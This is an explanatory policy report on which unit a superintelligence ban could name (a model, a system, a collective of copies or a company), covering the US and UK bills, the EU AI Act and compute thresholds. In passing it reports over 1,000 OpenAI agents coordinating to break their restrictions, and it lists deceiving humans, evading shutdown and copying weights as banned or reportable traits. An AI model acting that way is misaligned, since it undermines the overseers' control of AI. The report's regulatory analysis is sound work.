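# What a superintelligence ban should regulate: the model, the system, the collective or the company

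## The four things a ban on superintelligence could name

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive work. Members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament have put forward bills to forbid it, and some campaigners want a worldwide ban. A ban has to name a kind of object, so that an inspector can examine one and decide whether it is banned. With current AI, it could name any of four things that people call "an AI": a trained model, the running system around a model, a large group of copies that work together, or a company that does most of its work with AI.

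### From weights to companies

Today's leading AI programs are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers the network multiplies by. Developers set them by training the network, which means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The weights usually stay fixed after release. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy to another machine.

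*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the weights, which are the numbers set by training, plus the architecture, which is the exact specification of how those numbers combine to turn an input into an output. GPT-3.5, which powered the chatbot ChatGPT in early 2023, is a model. Under the paper's test, any further part belongs to the model only if it consists of trained numbers. A small add-on that a developer trains and attaches to a finished model counts. The standing instructions that set a chatbot's manner (the system prompt) do not, and neither do the documents a chatbot looks up or the setting that makes its choice of words more or less random.

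A model needs a scaffold, also called a harness, to open a file or send an email. The scaffold is ordinary software that connects the model to tools and memory and runs it in a loop. When the model's output contains a request to search the web, the scaffold performs the search, adds the result to the model's next input, and continues until the task ends. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on the law of AI agents, uses self-replication to illustrate the difference between a model and the software around it. A model can only write a script for copying files, and the copying happens if a poorly isolated computer then runs the script.

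A system is the model together with the software, tools, memory and computing power that run it. ChatGPT is a system, and so is a coding agent that edits files on a programmer's laptop. Sun and colleagues require only one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects them. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes the same distinction between models and systems, stating that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". Industry usage is looser. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7, as the products grew to include more than the model. Sun and colleagues also leave open whether a system includes the tools an agent uses, which matters if the tool is, say, a public search engine.

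A copy is one running instance of a model. If ten thousand people talk to the same chatbot at once, the operator runs the same weights for all of them, and no conversation affects the others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes how copies differ from human colleagues. An operator can duplicate a copy's memory along with its weights, so one copy halfway through a task can become fifty copies at the same point. The operator can also halt copies and resume them later. Identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging the numerical corrections that training makes to the weights.

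A collective is many copies of one AI, or many different AI agents, working on shared goals. Ten thousand copies that divide up one research project are a collective, but the ten thousand conversations at noon are not. Small collectives already exist. Genewein and colleagues cite groups of agents that propose new uses for existing drugs and then run tournaments among the proposals. They imagine that much larger collectives could be near-identical copies that share knowledge continuously and cooperate closely, or a varied population of specialists that organises itself through something like a market. An inspector could fairly easily draw a boundary around near-identical copies under one operator, but would find it much harder to say where a market ends.

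Finally, a company is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and can be sued. A software company could do most of its work with AI if, for example, six people supervised several thousand copies of an AI model that wrote, tested and sold the product.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest", and he distinguishes three forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions word for word.

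A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". The usual example is a human brain simulated on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) describes such a brain running at ten thousand times human speed, which would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

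A quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, thinks no more slowly than a person does and is "vastly qualitatively smarter". He compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and other animals, and says it could do intellectual work that people cannot in practice do at all.

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". This standard is demanding because existing organisations are also cognitive systems, so a collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform them too. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of general AI, similarly interprets Bostrom as measuring machines against the combined intellect of humanity, not only against one person.

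Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), allowed that "an ensemble of networked computers" might be a superintelligence but excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the 2014 book, gives another example of how slow organisations are. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react at once, but the company did its thinking about theft months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures. Both observations depend on the staff being human. A company of fast copies with a shared memory might well hold the kind of conversation Bostrom thought impossible, so his reason for excluding companies gets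 weaker as copies replace employees.

The three forms of superintelligence come from different sources. Quality depends mostly on the weights, so a good test of the model has a fair chance of detecting it. Speed also depends on the hardware, since the same weights run faster on better machines. Collective superintelligence depends on how many copies there are and how well they are organised. A law that names only the model therefore targets quality and could miss the other two.

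How much this matters depends on whether speed and numbers can produce superintelligence from a model that lacks it. The reading-group guide gives some reasons to doubt that numbers can. The work has to divide into parts, the parts have to communicate, and ten people looking for a single fact online find it only a little sooner than one person would. But Bostrom argues that each form could eventually bring about the others, so all three could achieve the same things. If he is right, a ban that stops one form and permits the rest would only delay the form it stops.

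Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the bar very high. In their account, a single ASI may consist of millions of copies, but it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. With a bar that high, it hardly matters for forecasting whether the ASI is an individual or a group. But an inspector testing a system against that bar would still need to know how many copies to run.

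### The thing measured, the act forbidden, the person liable

Drink-driving laws set a limit on the alcohol in a person's body, forbid driving above it, and punish the driver. A ban on superintelligence also has to specify whose capability counts, which act it forbids, and who is liable for a breach. These are easy to confuse when a ban refers to a "system", because people use that word for both the software and the whole enterprise around it.

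*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by US members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, measures an "artificial intelligence system", but the ban is on developing or deploying it and applies to every "person or entity". The British bill described in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* also targets AI systems, identified by what they could do to human authorities, and backs its ban on development with new criminal offences.

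A Chinese criminal case shows that a court can treat a model, the system built on it and the system's makers separately. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court looked instead at how they had altered the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. So even if the capability came from the model, the offence lay in building and running the system, and the system's makers were liable.

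Regulators can also target one layer when the problem is in another. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, the service, partly over personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model. OpenAI owned both, so the mismatch did little harm. If one company had run the service and another had owned the model, the order could have fallen on a company that couldn't change the weights. Companies often build agents on other companies' models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that such an agent gives the law two objects to regulate, and that different companies may be responsible for them.

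Which acts are worth forbidding also depends on which of the four a ban names. Training creates a model, and connecting a model to tools creates a system. Running more copies of a model creates a collective, which takes more computers but no new training. A company comes to depend on AI through a series of staffing decisions, each of which may look unimportant. If a statute forbids only "developing" a superintelligence, and a court reads that word to mean training, a firm could legally assemble a superintelligent collective from a lawful model.

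Liability is more settled. Laura Gallagher, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Out-Law that it will continue to rest with the people and organisations that design, deploy and use AI. A court can only fine organisations and fine or imprison people, whatever the law tells inspectors to measure.

### One set of weights in four settings

Suppose a developer finishes training a model, and an inspector has to find out whether it is superintelligent at research. The test task is to design an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic.

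An inspector who types questions into a chat window and reads the answers comes closest to testing the model itself, but the developer's system prompt and filters still affect those answers. If a filter blocks an answer, for example, the result reflects the filter. Removing the prompt and filters helps, but a model still needs some interface to receive questions and return answers, so every test of a model is in practice a test of a system, even if a very simple one.

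Next the developer puts the same weights into an agent. The scaffold lets the agent search the scientific literature, run simulations and keep notes, and it works for three days without a break. The inspector is now testing the weights together with the scaffold, the tools, the permissions and three days of computing power. A better scaffold next month could produce a different score. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects to the EU's approach, arguing that an agent's behaviour depends on the tools, permissions and interfaces it can reach, so the risk is not fully determined when the developer trains the model or puts it on the market.

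Then the developer starts ten thousand copies of the agent. Some plan, some simulate candidate enzymes, some check the others' work, and all of them read and write a shared memory. A test of one agent no longer covers what is running. To test the collective, the inspector needs enough computing power to run ten thousand copies and the rules by which they divide the work. The inspector also has to choose how many copies to test, because the weights don't determine that number. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade lasted another ten years, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold. For each copy that runs today, that would be enough in principle to run more copies than there are people. They warn that the trends may not last.

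Finally, a company gives jobs to the copies, which still have the same weights as the model in the chat window. The copies choose research projects, order laboratory work from outside firms, draft contracts and manage a small human staff who sign the documents. The company rents the model from the developer and could switch to a competitor's next month. The company's capability includes its money, suppliers and employees, so an inspector has no single object to test. The practical way to assess it is to audit what the company has produced and how.

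This leaves a legislator with five options. A ban could name the model and forbid training one that exceeds the threshold. It could name the system and forbid building or running it, or name the collective and count all the copies together. It could name the company and regulate it based on what it can do with AI. Or it could name none of the four and limit the inputs they depend on, which are advanced chips, large training runs and the research that makes both more productive.

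## What the proposed bans of 2025 and 2026 name

The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 are a public statement, a British bill and two bills in the US Congress. All three bills apply to "AI systems", a term that can cover anything from one chatbot to a fleet of cooperating agents. The American bills also set numerical thresholds for the computing power used in training, which is a property of the model rather than the whole system. Neither the sponsors' summaries nor the press accounts mention a rule for counting copies of a model together.

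### The Future of Life Institute statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists whose research led to today's neural networks. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support.

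The statement doesn't define superintelligence. Its preamble describes something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", without specifying whether this is a model, a system, a group of copies or a company. "All humans" is also ambiguous, because a program might outperform every individual mathematician and still produce less than all mathematicians combined.

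The vagueness probably helps a petition, since people who disagree about what a superintelligence would look like can all sign it. The statement arguably also covers a fleet of copies, because anyone who assembles a superintelligent fleet has developed superintelligence in the ordinary sense. But an inspector would have to decide what to inspect before enforcing it.

### How the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines its target

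Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill's two main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI more generally until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and safety rules in place.

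Sanders and Casar described superintelligence differently before and after they introduced the bill. Their one-page summary of 3 September covered any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of people in a broad range of fields. Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to an AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance "across most domains". Press accounts of the introduced bill follow the later version. For example, the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, refers to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. These are all paraphrases or summaries, and a court would apply the words of the bill itself, which could still contain phrases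 that the later summaries leave out.

According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), superintelligence usually means AI beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. A ban on systems that "match" people therefore covers AGI as well. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. The 3 September wording might therefore have covered a product that was already on its way to customers. Under the later wording, a prosecutor would have to show that the AI does better than people, and in most domains rather than a broad range of them. There is no agreed list of domains for working out what "most" means.

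The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" matters most for the choice of unit. Suppose a model falls short of human performance in a chat window but exceeds it once someone adds a search tool and a memory. A programmer can add them in an afternoon, so the phrase would probably bring the bare model under the ban. The owner of the weights would have to consider every system that someone could easily build with them. Without the phrase, the ban would cover the finished system, but the same weights without the tools might be lawful. The phrase doesn't clearly cover copies. Starting another nine thousand copies leaves each one unchanged, so a defendant could argue that nothing has been modified.

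Under an alternative test, the bill also covers AI with sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, even if the AI isn't better than people at most kinds of thinking. This test suits a collective better than a comparison with human thinking does, because the people who overthrow governments usually act in organised groups, which can succeed without any member being exceptionally intelligent. A large group of copies might be able to do the same even if no single copy could. Whether they could would also depend on their money and access to computer networks, so testing the weights alone couldn't settle the question.

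In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites the July 2026 incident in which over 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged messages and worked together to break their restrictions. But the sponsors' definition of 23 September refers to "an AI", in the singular. Journalists haven't distinguished models from systems either. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* says the bill bans superintelligent "models", then describes them as systems.

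Accounts also differ on which acts the bill forbids. The sponsors list developing and deploying. Tom's Guide, in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, adds acquiring and distributing, while the Hong Kong news site HK01, in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, adds owning and funding. A ban on owning superintelligence would apply to weights that nobody is running, while a ban on deploying it would apply only once somebody puts the AI to use. A ban on funding would apply to investors who never handle the weights or run the system.

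### Precursor characteristics

As well as superintelligent systems, the bill targets systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Uplift means the help an AI gives someone beyond what they could manage without it. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

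These characteristics could cover a fleet of copies that falls outside the definition of superintelligence. An inspector can test one copy for the ability to help design a weapon. If it has that ability, running ten thousand copies is also unlawful, and the inspector doesn't have to measure what they can do together.

The drawback is that these terms, read literally, could ban many AI products that are nowhere near superintelligence. Any chatbot that can play a bluffing game has some capacity to deceive humans, and a coding agent that improves its own scaffold is arguably modifying its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the final text or the department's rules could narrow these terms. Press accounts disagree on how strict this part is. Roll Call and HK01 describe a ban, while The Standard writes only that the bill would "restrict" systems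 that could help create superintelligence.

Recursive self-improvement is difficult to attribute to one model. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, published by Common Dreams, reports that Casar called it a critical target of the bill and described it as AI building more advanced versions of itself without human input. A company would need many copies of the model, many chips, and software to run the experiments. A single copy might not be able to carry out the whole process, so a test of the model on its own could miss it.

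The sponsors also expect different remedies. According to their release, the new department would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities and the "destruction" of superintelligence. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Disconnecting a system leaves the model's weights intact, while destroying the model means deleting every copy of them. If a superintelligence consisted of ten thousand cooperating copies of an otherwise lawful model, the department would have to decide whether to stop those copies or delete the model, which thousands of ordinary customers might also be using.

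### The pause and its compute threshold

The pause has a clearer trigger than the ban. According to The Standard, the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, meaning single calculations such as one addition or multiplication. The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations per second, would reach it in about twelve days. A model's training total is easier to check than a claim about superhuman thinking, because developers can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

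The bill calls what it regulates a system, but the number of training operations is a property of the model and doesn't change when a company adds tools, doubles the number of copies or lets them share a memory. In this respect the pause resembles a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, which limits chips and training runs directly.

During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covers (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model), or deploy ones they had not yet released. They could still run a million copies of a model they had already released. Whether they could also improve the scaffold around those copies depends on what "modify" means. Adding a memory tool would be a modification if the system includes its scaffold, but if only the weights count, companies could keep improving their AI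 this way throughout the pause.

After the pause, according to Roll Call, companies would submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get final approval before deploying it publicly. These plans would be a natural place to ask how many copies of an AI a company intends to run and how the copies will cooperate. But if approval applies only to public deployment, a company might be able to run many copies for its own research without it.

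### Who would be punished

Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide.

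Company decision-makers and people who don't work for an AI company could face fines and up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly break certain provisions. Employees who aren't decision-makers would face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to HK01. Covering people outside companies matters because somebody could download a model's public weights and build a banned system at home.

Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk. That is easier to prove against a manager who ignored a failed safety test than against one who kept adding copies of a model that had passed, because the second manager could say that each copy was lawful and that nobody had warned them the total might not be. A developer who had measured how performance rose with the number of copies would find it harder to claim ignorance, so a bill that punishes recklessness could discourage companies from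 measuring this unless it also required them to.

### The UK bill

The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Out-Law described, is narrower than the American bill because it defines a banned system by its power to neutralise human authorities.

This is similar to the disempowerment test in the American bill, and it doesn't need a list of cognitive domains or a decision about which humans to compare the AI with. It also focuses the law on the harm that most worries its supporters. A hospital's program could diagnose better than every doctor and still be lawful if it had no means of threatening a government.

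Nobody can run the test directly. Inspectors would have to use simulations and narrower tests, such as hacking exercises, to infer whether a system could defeat the police or the army. The answer would depend on how well those authorities could defend themselves, so the same system might be banned in a small country but lawful in a large one, and its status might change from year to year. The test can treat a fleet as one threat only if a court accepts that the fleet is one system. Because the bill's criminal offences enforce a ban on development, they might not apply to an operator who only rented more computers.

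### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI to take part, but it would not ban superintelligence. Developers who refused, or who deployed an advanced system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it.

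The bill's programme would assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, and would draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Congress Docket, an unofficial summary, lists long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance among the elements of the bill's definition of superintelligence. Long-term operation is a trait of a running system, because a model that only answers one question at a time can't work on its own for a month. The definition therefore covers more than test scores.

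The duty to take part depends on the amount of computation used in training, not on that definition. An advanced system is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the Sanders–Casar pause but outside the Hawley–Blumenthal programme. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of an advanced system, which Congress would have to approve.

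The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which puts three different things under one name. "Program" might cover the software that coordinates a fleet, but the fleet would still fall outside the testing programme if the model underneath was trained with too little computing power. The bill also defines "deployment" as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so a developer that used an advanced system only inside its own offices would not be deploying it. The developer would still have to take part in the testing programme, and the government could ask it for the weights, training data and code, but the ban on deploying without compliance would not apply to that internal use.

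One provision of S. 2938 comes close to addressing how many copies of an AI are running. It would require, within 360 days, a plan for permanent federal oversight that outlines continuous monitoring of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud deployments. The bill's definition of computing power covers running AI as well as training it. An agency with such data could notice a company starting a million copies. But the plan would only propose this monitoring, and the bill sets no limit on running AI.

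### A fleet of copies below the line

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the lower of the two American thresholds. Each copy does a little worse than a competent professional in most fields and shows none of the precursor characteristics. The company then runs ten thousand copies with a shared memory, and together they outperform any research institute. Leaving aside whether such a fleet is possible, the table shows how each text would apply to it.

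| Text | Measured object | Trigger | Forbidden act | Who is liable | The fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute statement | None | "Superintelligence" | Development | Nobody named | Covered in spirit, but nothing to enforce |
| Sanders–Casar bill, permanent ban | An AI system | Exceeds human cognition across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Developing and deploying; some accounts add owning, acquiring, distributing or funding | Companies and individuals | Covered only if the copies count as one AI |
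| Sanders–Casar bill, precursors | An AI system | Weapons uplift, deception, self-modification and similar capabilities | Probably the same acts | Companies and individuals | Missed, unless the fleet counts as one system and shows a precursor |
| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | A system, measured by its training | At least 10^25 training operations | Training, modifying, fine-tuning; deploying unreleased systems | Companies and individuals | Missed |
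| UK bill | An AI system | Power to neutralise human authorities | Development | Whoever commits the new offences | Covered only if the copies count as one system with that power |
| S. 2938 | A model, program or tool | More than 10^26 training operations | Refusing to join the testing programme, or deploying without complying | Developers and anyone who deploys | Missed |

The thresholds don't cover the company because it never trained a large model. Raising the training compute to 3 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the model under the pause, but if the company had released it before the law took effect, it could still run any number of copies. In both cases, the number of copies doesn't affect whether the pause applies.

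Where the entry in the table is "only if", a judge would decide the outcome. The argument for treating the fleet as one system is that the copies share the same weights, memory, owner and goal, and that none of them does the whole job alone. On that view, ten thousand copies form one system just as ten thousand machines can form one data centre. The argument against is that each copy can run without the others, and that the sponsors wrote about "an AI" when they could have written about groups.

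American criminal law strengthens the second argument. When a criminal statute remains truly ambiguous, courts tend to read it in the defendant's favour, under the rule of lenity. A defendant facing 20 years in prison would have good reason to invoke that rule. A regulator could still order the company to stop if the department's rules counted the copies together, but Congress would have to grant that power in words that cover more than one copy.

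### After the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, according to HK01. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original House sponsor of the bill, called for a pause, regulation of the industry and a superintelligence ban "on day 1" of the new Congress. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these are three separate demands, and that a statutory ban would outlast the pause because only Congress could reverse it.

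According to The Standard, H.R. 10538 is before the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and S. 5493 is before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where S. 2938 also went. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the current session ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce theirs, and could use the opportunity to define "system" and add a rule for copies.

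President Trump could still veto the Sanders–Casar bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In September he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", Common Dreams reported. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, and the bill would require similar approval. Some groups that want tighter controls are hesitant too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed.

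## How EU and US laws divide duties between models, systems and developers

The EU's AI Act places some duties on whoever supplies an AI model and others on whoever supplies an AI system, while laws in California, New York and Illinois place duties on companies that have trained very large models. None of these laws bans superintelligence, but their drafters had to settle questions that a ban would also raise, such as when a modified model counts as a new one.

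### Three definitions in the AI Act

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The definition sets no size limit and doesn't mention copies, so ten thousand coordinated agents might count as one system or as ten thousand.

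A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. The definition leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, is a system based on a general-purpose AI model that can serve a variety of purposes. A recruitment program that runs on the same model and can only rank job applicants is an AI system, but not a general-purpose one. The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI covers only models. According to *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models*, the rules for a general-purpose system depend on its risk class, as they do for any other system.

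The EU AI Act has no category for agents. According to the European Commission's service desk for the Act, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system because it has some form of interface. An inspector would therefore have to apply both the rules for models and the rules for systems to the same product.

"Significant generality" is hard for a company to check, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set a numerical threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model is presumably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model's actual capabilities override this threshold. A speech-transcription model that took 10^24 operations to train doesn't qualify if it can do nothing else, while a model below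 the threshold does if it turns out to be broadly capable. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act has a stricter tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard compares models with each other rather than with people, so it rises as the industry advances. A superintelligence ban needs a fixed standard, because under a relative one the first superintelligence would become the benchmark for later models.

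The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will reach it, which can mean before training starts. A developer can contest the presumption but must prove that its model is weaker than the leading ones. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission treats a dangerous capability as present even when the developer has measures to contain it.

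The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's autonomy and scalability, the tools it can reach, and how many businesses and individuals use it. Some of these criteria describe the systems around a model, but the designation applies to the model itself, and the duties fall on its provider.

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At full speed, the ten thousand chips would reach 10^25 operations in about twelve days, but at 40% of that speed they would need about 29. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that took slightly more than 10^25.

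The choice of what to count matters more than the error. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best ten, the computing power for all 100 counts. The power used to test a model doesn't count, and neither does the power used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. A distilled model could therefore inherit much of its parent's ability and still fall below 10^25. Running the finished model for customers doesn't count either, however many copies run.

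### Duties for models and duties for high-risk systems

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The Commission considers that reportable incidents include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control.

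The duties last for as long as the model does, a period the Commission defines as starting with the main training run and including everything the provider does to the model afterwards. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that further training by the original provider therefore never creates a new model, however much computing power it takes. The provider can't escape its duties by renaming an update, and it must keep assessing the risk as the model changes.

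Separate duties apply to high-risk systems, and they depend on what the system is for. These systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, among other sensitive uses, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses and in August 2027 for the products. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

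A superintelligence ban could not sort systems by purpose, as the EU AI Act does. Under the Act, a crude program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but an agent that designs enzymes better than any chemist might not be, because enzyme design isn't a listed use. The Act also bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them unfairly because of the score. That ban applies however capable the AI is.

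Under Article 25, a customer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider, with the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Substantial modification is hard to judge in systems that keep learning. An employer that uses a general office agent to reject job applicants becomes a provider because it has given the agent a high-risk purpose. The original supplier must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Providers of high-risk systems also need written agreements with the companies that supply the parts, including the model. Running nine thousand more copies of a system for its existing purpose would not obviously trigger any of these rules.

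### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often take another firm's model and train it further. The preamble to the EU AI Act recognises that this can produce a new model but doesn't specify when. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new model if it has significantly changed the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes this has happened if the company used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

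Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A hospital group that fine-tunes it on medical records with 2 × 10^23 operations has used less than 1% of the original amount and remains a user of the model. A laboratory that adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations has used 40% of the original amount and becomes a provider. Because the original was a systemic-risk model, the Act presumes that the new one is too, so the laboratory must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. Its documentation under Article 53 covers only its own changes.

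Developers often keep their training totals secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold that the original model had passed. The results can be very different:

| Training compute of the original | One-third line if the modifier knows it | Line if the modifier cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 (general-purpose) | 6.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
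| 3 × 10^25 (systemic risk) | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^26 (systemic risk) | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In the last row, the threshold is thirty times lower if the developer keeps its compute total private. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations for fine-tuning would then become the provider of a systemic-risk model, but would not if the developer had published the total, even though the modified model is the same in both cases.

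The test can also miss large changes made in small steps. If three companies in a row each added 30% of the original computing power, the total would nearly double, but on a literal reading none of them would become a provider. The Commission could still decide otherwise, since it calls the one-third line indicative. It concedes that few modifications reach the line today, and its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances.

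For a ban, the bigger limitation is that the test measures only training. Improving a model's scaffold doesn't count toward the limit, however much more the model can then do. The company has built a system, and how the rules for systems apply to it depends only on the system's purpose.

Fine-tuning through a developer's online service also makes it unclear who modified the model, because the customer supplies the data while the developer's machines change the weights. The Commission decides case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. An agent company that never holds the weights could therefore use a lot of computing power for fine-tuning and still not count as the modifier.

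### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws apply only to developers of "frontier models". The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any further training that the developer applies to an earlier model. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year, including those of its affiliates.

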